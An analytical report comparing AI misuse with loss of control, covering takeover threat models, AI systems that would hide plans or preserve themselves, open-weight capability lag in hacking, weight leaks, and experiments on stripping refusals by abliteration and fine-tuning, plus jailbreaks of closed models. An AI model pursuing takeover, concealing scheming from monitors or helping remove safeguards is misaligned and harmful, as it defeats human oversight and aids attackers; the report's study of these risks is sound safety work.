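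Another participant replied that a coup would not reduce the danger so straightforwardly. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems, because most people who could check those systems would oppose the plot. A disobedient system could use the coup to take power for itself. If the AI handed power to the plotters, it was probably obedient, so an AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup. If the chance of an AI takeover had been only 5%, the coup would have doubled the expected loss from 5% to 10%. Davidson agreed that efforts to prevent one kind of takeover can affect the other, but didn't think that preventing coups usually makes an AI takeover more likely.

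### How capture could lead to loss of control

The two risks also overlap because someone who seizes a system may be less able or less willing to control it. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this makes the release of AGI, whether by choice, leak or theft, one of the most irresponsible acts imaginable.

Aguirre expects copies of AGI to spread quickly because software is easy to copy and AGI would be extremely useful. Someone, perhaps only for amusement, would then remove the safeguards, as users did soon after each release of Meta's Llama models. The unrestricted copies could earn money, rent computers, and copy and improve themselves. Aguirre compares them to invasive species such as the cane toad, which people introduced into places where little could stop it from spreading. He thinks that if AGI is widely released, it is virtually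 inevitable that humans will eventually lose their place as the dominant beings on Earth.

One step in this argument needs more support. Training a model to stop refusing requests makes it more obedient to its new owner, but does not by itself give it goals of its own. A model can be dangerous because it will write malware for anyone, without trying to escape human control. Aguirre is describing a system that can work at an expert level without supervision, and his comparison with an invasive species works only if the system's copies can support themselves. An early-stage system would still depend on people to run and protect it.

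Capture could lead to loss of control in other ways. Bengio notes that an operator could explicitly tell an AI to preserve itself, and that some groups want superintelligence to replace humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that misuse can corrupt AI training, which might leave the next system with dangerous goals. A thief in a hurry might skip the tests and monitoring that the original developer considered essential. All of these become more dangerous as the captured system becomes more capable.

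Fear of misuse could also increase the risk of loss of control. Bengio warns that a country racing to build AGI before its adversaries would have less time to make it safe, which might make a rogue AI more likely. He concludes that governments must deal with the two risks together.

Defences against the two risks partly overlap. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo compares an AI that tricks another AI into doing something harmful with a person who does the same by jailbreaking it, or finding requests that get around its safeguards. A model that reliably resists one kind of manipulation may also resist the other. Ngo also argues that both risks differ radically depending on the actor. An AI that betrays a lone criminal can do less damage than one that betrays the army it works for.

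### Whether defenders would have time to respond

Most bad actors would have to use a system weaker than the best one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones and expects this gap to continue. If the leading developers had their own systems under control, they could use the six months to warn others and prepare for a dangerous open model. Even after its release, their systems would be stronger than the open model. Alexander also notes that someone with today's open weights can use a model but cannot easily improve on it, whereas critics of OpenAI's original plan to be open feared that anyone with its algorithms could become a leading developer.

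The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, makes a related argument in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). If more computing power produces more intelligence, then good actors who have more of it and use it wisely should be able to defend themselves against many kinds of attack. He is fairly confident that this applies to hacking, since AI could give even a small charity a round-the-clock security team. He is less sure about biological weapons.

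The objection is strongest when attackers download an old model, but it doesn't apply to a thief who steals the newest model or a company leader who already controls it. And a better system may be of little use to defenders once an attacker has released a pathogen.

Alexander considers misuse more troubling than a takeover by an open model, but he thinks governments will get a warning. He argues that societies resist preparing for disasters but react strongly once a small one has happened. In his view, it therefore makes sense to spend political effort on prevention only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. That is true of a superintelligent AI, which would hide its plans until it was confident of winning, but not of hacking, because governments would act long before criminals had brought down the whole internet.

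Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. The median number of deaths in the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list is zero. He argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects a government to panic as soon as an AI-assisted anthrax attack kills two people.

Alexander acknowledges the main weakness in this argument, which is that biological attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so a large attack may become possible before a small one happens. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes four months and serious attempts happen on average once every ten years, there is about a 74% chance of no attempt, and so no warning, during the three years this takes. He answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as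 more deadly, and that hacking alone should get governments' attention.

A ban after the first attack would also leave existing copies in circulation, so the attack would be a useful warning only if the model used in it were too weak to cause a much larger disaster.

Barak disagrees that loss of control would come without warning. He observes that when current models fail, they usually misunderstand a task or pursue it in the wrong way, rather than secretly working towards an unrelated goal. Developers can therefore use models to monitor each other, and could detect signs of scheming before models become good at hiding it. He admits that scheming may still emerge in more capable systems. If he is right, loss of control is less likely and easier to prevent, which would bring misuse closer to it in importance.

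### What bad actors and AI systems might want

Most people who do serious harm want something they can get only if other people survive. An extortionist needs victims who can pay, and a dictator needs a country to rule. This limits the scale of most deliberate misuse.

An uncontrolled AI might not have this limit. A system with almost any long-term goal could find money, computers and power useful, and could prevent interference by disabling the people who might switch it off. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it credible but not established. One objection is that a moderate amount of power might be enough for most goals, and that gaining more could take a lot of effort. They answer that this doesn't apply to open-ended goals such as "maximize pleasure", and that a sufficiently superior AI might find it easy to disempower humanity.

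They also offer an argument that doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. Suppose aliens that could destroy humanity are on their way to Earth, and nobody can predict what they want. They may be peaceful, but few people would feel comfortable waiting to find out.

People's aims limit the damage from misuse less reliably when a weapon can do more harm than its user intends. A terrorist who wants to terrify one city might release a pathogen that spreads around the world. A few rare groups do want to end humanity. AI matters most to them if it supplies the skill they have lacked, because one successful attack could be enough to achieve that goal.

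Society has more opportunities to prevent misuse than loss of control. Whether someone carries out an attack depends on what they want, what equipment they can get and whether anyone is watching them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think these conditions matter much less against a sudden takeover by an AI that is already powerful enough to win. The conditions matter more if people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back.

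### If nobody can control advanced AI

The computer scientist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue in a book that it makes little difference who owns a superintelligence. As Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* reports, they believe that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would be fatal if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" created it. In this view, a terrorist who stole such a system could not use it for terrorism because it would not follow his orders, and it would not follow a well-meaning company's orders either.

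This is a serious objection to ranking misuse alongside loss of control, but it applies to superintelligence. People can already direct less capable systems, so misuse can happen before anyone builds a system that nobody can control. Capture could also matter to Yudkowsky and Soares if it gave more groups the means to build superintelligence, since it would take only one group building it to cause a disaster.

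A review in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, says their conclusion depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. If alignment is easy, most of the remaining danger will come from people. If it is impossible, preventing misuse will only protect the world until someone builds a system that is too powerful.

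### Attention to harms already occurring

Some counter-terrorism specialists complain that concern about loss of control takes attention away from people whom criminals and terrorists are already harming with AI. They say much of the charitable money for AI safety comes from a few funders who concentrate on catastrophic and existential risks. It is usually hard to persuade governments to prepare for an unlikely disaster, but the specialists think that in AI safety the unlikely disaster gets the money while fraud, radicalisation and child sexual exploitation get too little.

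People who put current harms first have a good case for spending more on them, particularly because investigators can see these harms and learn from them. But they assume that loss of control is very unlikely, which is one of the main points in dispute. A harm that is already happening can also be smaller than one that might happen in ten years.

People outside the field may have the opposite bias. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky observed that many people instinctively imagine humans misusing AI and find the idea of AI itself going to war with humanity comical. Neither group's focus is much evidence of which danger is greater.

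### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple way to compare the two risks is to multiply the chance of each catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. As an invented example, suppose that misuse has a 2% chance of killing 1% of people, and loss of control has a 0.5% chance of killing everyone. In a world of 8 billion people, the expected toll is 1.6 million deaths from misuse and 40 million from loss of control, which is 25 times as many even though misuse is four times as likely.

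The ranking changes under some other assumptions. Each row of the table below changes one part of the example.

| Assumption | Expected loss from misuse | Expected loss from loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Misuse kills 30% of people instead of 1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| The chance of loss of control is only 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| The 2% chance of misuse recurs every year for 30 years | 0.6% | 0.5% |
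| Misuse also has a 1% chance of causing a permanent dictatorship as bad as the death of half of humanity | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Half of the risk of loss of control comes from captured systems and counts towards misuse | 0.27% | 0.25% |

Attacks could recur for thirty years only if governments learned very little from each one, which is hard to believe if Alexander is right about how they react. The dictatorship row is harder to dismiss, because a 1% chance of a permanent dictatorship adds an expected loss of 0.5%, as much as the whole risk from loss of control. That estimate also depends on a moral judgement about how bad life under a permanent dictator would be. In the last row, preventing capture becomes the more valuable goal even though ordinary misuse is no worse than before. Someone who accepts Aguirre's argument might put the captured share at well over half.

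The table leaves out people who have not been born yet. If they count, extinction becomes much worse than a disaster that kills 1% of people, because humanity can recover from the smaller disaster. A permanent dictatorship also becomes worse, since future generations would live under it.

The smaller risk may be the better one to work on. In the original example, halving the risk of misuse would save 0.01% of humanity in expectation, twice as many people as reducing the risk of loss of control by a hundredth.

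## Measurements of how fast capabilities spread

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It limits how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with abilities previously available only through a monitored service. Scott Alexander put the lag at about six months. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from two to ten months, depending on the model and the tests.

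### Hacking ability

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background who knows little about security, eight need more than ten years' experience, and the other 44 fall in between. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

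AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack on a simulated network without human help. One test, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. On this test, V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than the four to seven months AISI gives as its overall result.

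AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. The networks have no defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty, so a well-guarded company would be harder to attack.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap has apparently narrowed, though two models are not much evidence of a trend. AISI warns that its results don't apply to other capabilities, so they don't show how far open models lag in biology. It also declines to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026 with two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

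The open models were much cheaper to run. AISI measured usage in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. At the developers' advertised prices, a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but this would achieve little if V4-Pro got stuck at the same step every time. The saving is more useful on short tasks. For the short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

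Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On this test, the open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, one of April's big jumps in capability, about four months later. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, so it gains if people consider open ones dangerous.

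Broader tests show a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines several measures of hacking ability and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the level closed models reached six to seven months earlier. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2, which was released eight months before GLM-5.3.

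Irregular also found a problem with tests that use public software. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which makes a planted change easier to spot. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw would have no clean version for comparison. Closed models also use remembered code, so this may inflate the scores of both open and closed models without changing the lag between them much.

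### General ability

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using this index, the group found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at three months.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model matched closed models that were only two months old. It did worse on the private tests that CAISI included. Private tests are a better guide to what someone could do with a downloaded model on a new problem, because a model's training data may include the questions from a public test, or very similar ones. CAISI also committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick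 the ones that favoured American models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model equal in general ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, as it had on AISI's short tasks.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models lagged behind closed models that the public could use. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on release. Raschka notes that developers of closed models may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

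| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the best | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
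| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch's general estimate rose by a month while AISI's estimate for hacking fell, and the studies used different tests. But even a steady lag means that open models improve about as fast as closed ones. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, people will probably be able to download an open model with the same ability by the autumn.

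That could change if the few companies that release the best open-weight models decided to hold them back. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

### Why abilities spread

An open release gives later developers a place to start. Developers usually train a base model on an enormous amount of text, which is expensive, and then improve it with further training, called post-training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2. On a difficult set of Anthropic's hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 solved none and GLM-5.3 solved 4%. Other groups can also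 start from GLM-5.2's published weights, but they would need their own training data, computing power and skilled staff to make similar progress.

Developers also learn from each other's publications. Moonshot released a technical report alongside the weights of Kimi K3, according to TechInformed. Such a report can save a rival many failed experiments by describing which methods worked.

Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model of December 2025 with a fifth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, yet V3.2 scored 20 points higher on the index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computation, although Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. It is unclear from these comparisons how much of the reduction came from better methods and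 how much from distillation.

### Disputes over distillation

Anthropic's accusation of February 2026 covered more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Particle News reports that Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share, about 1%, gives little support to the US agencies' claim that distillation is the core of DeepSeek's strategy, though the agencies also accuse the company of distilling other developers' models.

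Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, data about the requests and the infrastructure behind them. It found no evidence that the Chinese government had directly coordinated the campaigns.

Distillation on this scale need not be expensive. If each exchange cost three cents, a hypothetical price, 16 million exchanges would cost $480,000. That is a tiny fraction of what it costs to develop a leading model, although the company would still have to pay for its own training.

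The Decoder reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a new accusation, that the company had distilled an Anthropic model. China's Ministry of Commerce gave the government's first direct reply in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries. Both claims could be true, since companies often distil their own models, but distillation being common would not answer the accusation against Moonshot.

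The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's test results support the accusation, because the model trails the leading American ones by a wide margin in hacking. A distilled model is trained on answers from the service it copies, and those answers would include few good examples of hacking if the service refused to provide them. But a company that concentrated on other skills could get the same results without distillation.

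The evidence against Z.ai is also weak. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. GPT-5.5 had been available for less than eight weeks when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which left little time to distil it, though post-training can be quick. Similar answers from two models would not prove the accusation either, because the internet now contains much text written by American models, and a developer might train on it without opening a fraudulent account.

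If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, American companies could lengthen the lag by detecting and closing the accounts used for it, but this would make much less difference if those developers depend mostly on their own research.

### Leaks and thefts

Model weights have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face without the company's permission. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it and said the model was old.

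The Google case is the best-established theft of AI secrets because a jury convicted Linwei Ding, but he took documents rather than a model. The unauthorised use of Mythos is less certain because the evidence is mainly press reports, and the users reportedly never had the weights.

In all four cases, the people responsible apparently had legitimate access through the developer, a customer or a contractor, or knew someone who did. None involved an outsider who broke into a developer's network and copied the weights of its best model. This is only weak evidence that such a theft has never happened, because a spy agency that succeeded would keep quiet and the developer might not notice.

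### Whether a small team could rebuild a leading model

Z.ai's size indicates the resources a developer currently needs to stay within a few months of the leaders. CAISI reports that the company had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026. It is much smaller than its American rivals but far larger than a group of friends or a terrorist cell.

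The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability should fall as methods and chips improve. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today. If the cost of training an equally capable one falls 3-fold each year, it will be about $12 million after four years. If it falls 6-fold each year, it will be about $800,000 by then.

| Years from now | Cost if it falls 3-fold a year | Cost if it falls 6-fold a year |
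|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $167 million |
| 2 | $111 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $4.6 million |
| 4 | $12 million | $0.8 million |

A team with $30 million to spend on training would have to wait about three years at the slower rate or two at the faster one. It would also have to pay for staff, data and failed experiments. Progress might slow once developers have found the easiest savings.

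At present, such a team would do better to wait a few months and download an equally capable model than to rebuild one. Rebuilding would matter more if every developer stopped publishing the weights of dangerous models. By this arithmetic, withholding them would delay a small but well-funded group by a few years but would not keep the ability out of reach permanently.

If the leading developers doubled their spending on their best model every year, they would be spending $16 billion on one by the time the small team could rebuild today's best model for $12 million. The team's model would then be four years out of date. Defenders could use their much better models to fix software flaws before the team found them, though fixing software would not help against a pathogen.

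Anyone who captures a large model also has to run it. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. Most people would have to rent data-centre machines, which may leave a record with their owner. The cost is still modest for a determined group. At AISI's estimate of $46 per run, a thousand simulated attacks with GLM-5.2 would cost $46,000.

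Smaller models avoid much of this difficulty. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 study that found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that still holds, someone willing to wait a year could run a model at home that is as capable as today's best.

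## Experiments on whether safeguards survive in other hands

The filters, monitoring and account bans that protect a closed model are separate from the model, so they do nothing once someone else runs it. A developer can publish its filters (programs that check requests and answers) along with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that users can trivially switch them off, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

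They compare two OpenAI models to show how much the power to withdraw a model matters. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

Other safeguards are in the weights and go wherever the weights go. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, often using people's ratings of the models' answers. The information a model refuses to give is usually still in its weights, so anyone who can remove the refusal can get it. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less to extract from the model.

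### Removing refusals

In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 retraining a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 until it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. People have since developed a faster method called abliteration, which alters the weights to suppress refusals without retraining.

In May 2026, Financial Times journalists used a publicly available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times' reprint of their article. The altered model answered questions about the toxicity of ricin that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details. These results show that the altered models no longer refused such requests,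 but not that they provided information unavailable in a library.

The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and one person may download many models. Some users, such as armies that need answers about weapons and battlefield injuries, have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models before launch.

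The safeguards of newer models are not consistently harder to remove. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent open-weight models with their predecessors, using 972 harmful requests. After one removal method, the older OLMo model refused 3.6% of the requests and the newer one 65%. But after another method, the older Gemma model refused 26.6% and the newer one only 0.6%. Of 16 comparisons, only five showed a difference larger than the variation expected from repeating the removal. An attacker can choose whichever model and method work best, so resistant safeguards in one model family help little if those in another family of similar ability are easy to remove.

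Removing a model's safeguards can make it perform worse. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes modifying a military model to answer more of its users' questions. Raising the answer rate to 93% lowered its average performance by 14% on military tasks and 5.6% on general ones. Scores on one test of truthfulness fell by up to 21.8%, while scores on school mathematics did not fall measurably.

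*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports that removing models' tendency to refuse also changed other behaviour. The experiment gave models decisions that the originals had never refused to make. In both model families, the altered versions showed a consistent shift in optimism, gave justifications of a different length and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Their stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other.

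Such damage matters little to someone who asks a single question, but it could ruin a long task that the model carries out alone. A model that completes each step of a 30-step attack with 99% reliability will finish the attack 74% of the time. If stripping its safeguards lowers that reliability to 97%, it will finish only 40% of the time.

### A test with terrorist requests

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, has compared models stripped of their safeguards with ordinary ones. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports a pilot that covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The testers made nearly 2,500 requests based on the ways terrorists might use AI, giving some an openly harmful purpose, some a neutral one and some a research purpose. Each request was a single question in English, and the testers did not try again after a refusal.

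The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15%, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content. Around a third of all responses gave more usable help than a web search. When the testers changed the stated purpose to research and left the rest of the request the same, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

Two of the models had been stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. A terrorist can therefore get considerable help from ordinary models by lying about his purpose, but he doesn't need to lie if he downloads a stripped model. If the testers divided the requests evenly, each model received about 92, so the two stripped models differed by only about ten answers.

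The ordinary models' refusals also varied by topic. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security and planning. Developers seem to have concentrated on the questions they expected terrorists to ask.

These results need independent confirmation. Tech Against Terrorism devised the categories and paid for the pilot. Its executive director, Adam Hadley, runs the benchmark and has used its results to argue for stricter testing. The organisation also offers to work with developers on their own tests. The pilot covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse, and a high compliance rate doesn't mean the answers were correct.

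Every request was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have received a perfect score while being useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests, and tests whether their refusals withstand common attempts to bypass them.

Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest in the pilot, so whether a model was open or closed did not determine how well it did. Falcon3's result applies only to the version its developer released, and anyone with a copy can try to remove its safeguards.

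### Training that resists tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals last by preparing a model for later attempts to retrain it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed 15 such defences and found two main strategies. One tries to stop retraining from teaching the model to comply with harmful requests. The other lets the retraining proceed but tries to make it ruin the model's general ability, so that the model is useless to the attacker.

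With both strategies, the developer must finish the defence before releasing the weights, after which an attacker can study the model and train it for as long as they like. Yet most tests of these defences had used an attack of fixed length.

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences on four small open-weight models, using three training settings for each combination. They continued the same attack for longer and measured harmfulness along the way, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372. Under the most aggressive setting, the defended versions of Llama 3.1 finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

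Some of the defences partly worked. One kept harmfulness low on the Zephyr model throughout the attack, and in several other runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability. A defence that causes this loss has partly succeeded, since most attackers want a capable model. But a method that works on one model and fails on three gives a developer little assurance that it will work on another.

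In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of attacks, using nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 with published defences. For each model and attack, they tried up to 40 variations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same scale.

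The 10% limit prevents a common mistake, in which a badly damaged model scores high on harmfulness because it agrees to everything, although its answers would be of little practical use. Even with the limit, the defences largely failed. Hossain and colleagues also note that developers often claim that such defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of retraining, but other researchers have found in tests that the best last only several hundred.

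A model defended against retraining may still be vulnerable to simpler attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attacked defended models using well-known methods that don't involve fine-tuning, and raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the test. They propose training models to withstand abliteration too, but that would still prepare a model only for attacks its developer had thought of.

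### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, whereas refusal training is meant to hide knowledge a model already has. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats.

Their filter worked in two stages. First, a keyword list flagged documents that might be dangerous, and more than 90% of the data needed no further check. A small AI model then read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. Both stages together used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data.

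O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on biology questions that serve as a safe proxy for dangerous knowledge. On the version that made guessing hardest, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their performance on unrelated subjects was no worse. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by retraining them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this retraining, more than ten times as many as models with the best earlier defences.

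This protection depends more on the difficulty of finding good training material than on the cost of computing. The retraining took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. At a hypothetical rental price of $3 per chip per hour, it would have cost about $100, so an attacker could easily afford to continue for much longer. But the texts and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost more than $200,000 to create, according to the people who made them. Material about real weapons might be harder to assemble, and a group without experts would struggle to tell good information from bad, though a state's weapons programme would have much less difficulty.

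When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. Circuit breaking, a second defence that disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the relevant passage with the questions.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model may add little by finding a dangerous passage on the web, since a person could find it too. This argument is reassuring about bare facts, but less so about the explanations a capable model can add.

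They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, expecting it to make the models even more resistant. It did not help, and the models often did better on the test questions afterwards. The reason is uncertain, but the texts may have made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess well.

Their successful results come from small models that could not compete with others of the same size, and from tests of factual knowledge rather than laboratory work. Evidence from stronger models is mixed. OpenAI filtered the training data for its gpt-oss models, but Casper and colleagues cite a test in which that filtering was ineffective. Kawin Ethayarajh, a researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could leave models too "naive" to recognise malicious requests.

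### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous comes from a small share of all text. A developer can remove that text from the training data and still have a model that writes good letters and computer programs. Some biologists would find the model less useful, but most customers would not notice.

Hacking depends on skills that programmers also need. A model learns to find security flaws partly from the same code and bug reports that teach it to repair software. Removing all of this material would make the model worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* uses coding as an example of this conflict between safety and usefulness. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering training data can limit abilities so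 closely tied to beneficial ones.

Attackers can also get around filtered training data more easily in hacking than in biology, by supplying the information a model lacks. A biological attacker would have to find the missing knowledge before giving it to the model, but someone attacking a published program can simply provide the program's code. A model that understands code well may then find a flaw that no document in its training data described.

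Filtering is also a poor way to remove a general willingness to do harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt. They suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to explain a biological technique, but not to insult someone or agree to a criminal's request. A model may even need to have seen some harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

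Even in biology, one developer's data filtering protects the world only if other developers filter their data too. If two open-weight models are equally capable and only one was trained on filtered data, a bad actor will download the unfiltered one.

### Closed models can fail too

A closed model's safeguards can also fail. One method of attack is prompt injection, which means giving a model text designed to get around its safeguards. Attackers who had ten attempts succeeded about half the time, according to AI developers' figures in the *International AI Safety Report*'s update, although the success rate had been falling. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused the testers at first, but then gave them information that the agency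 judged viable for planning attacks.

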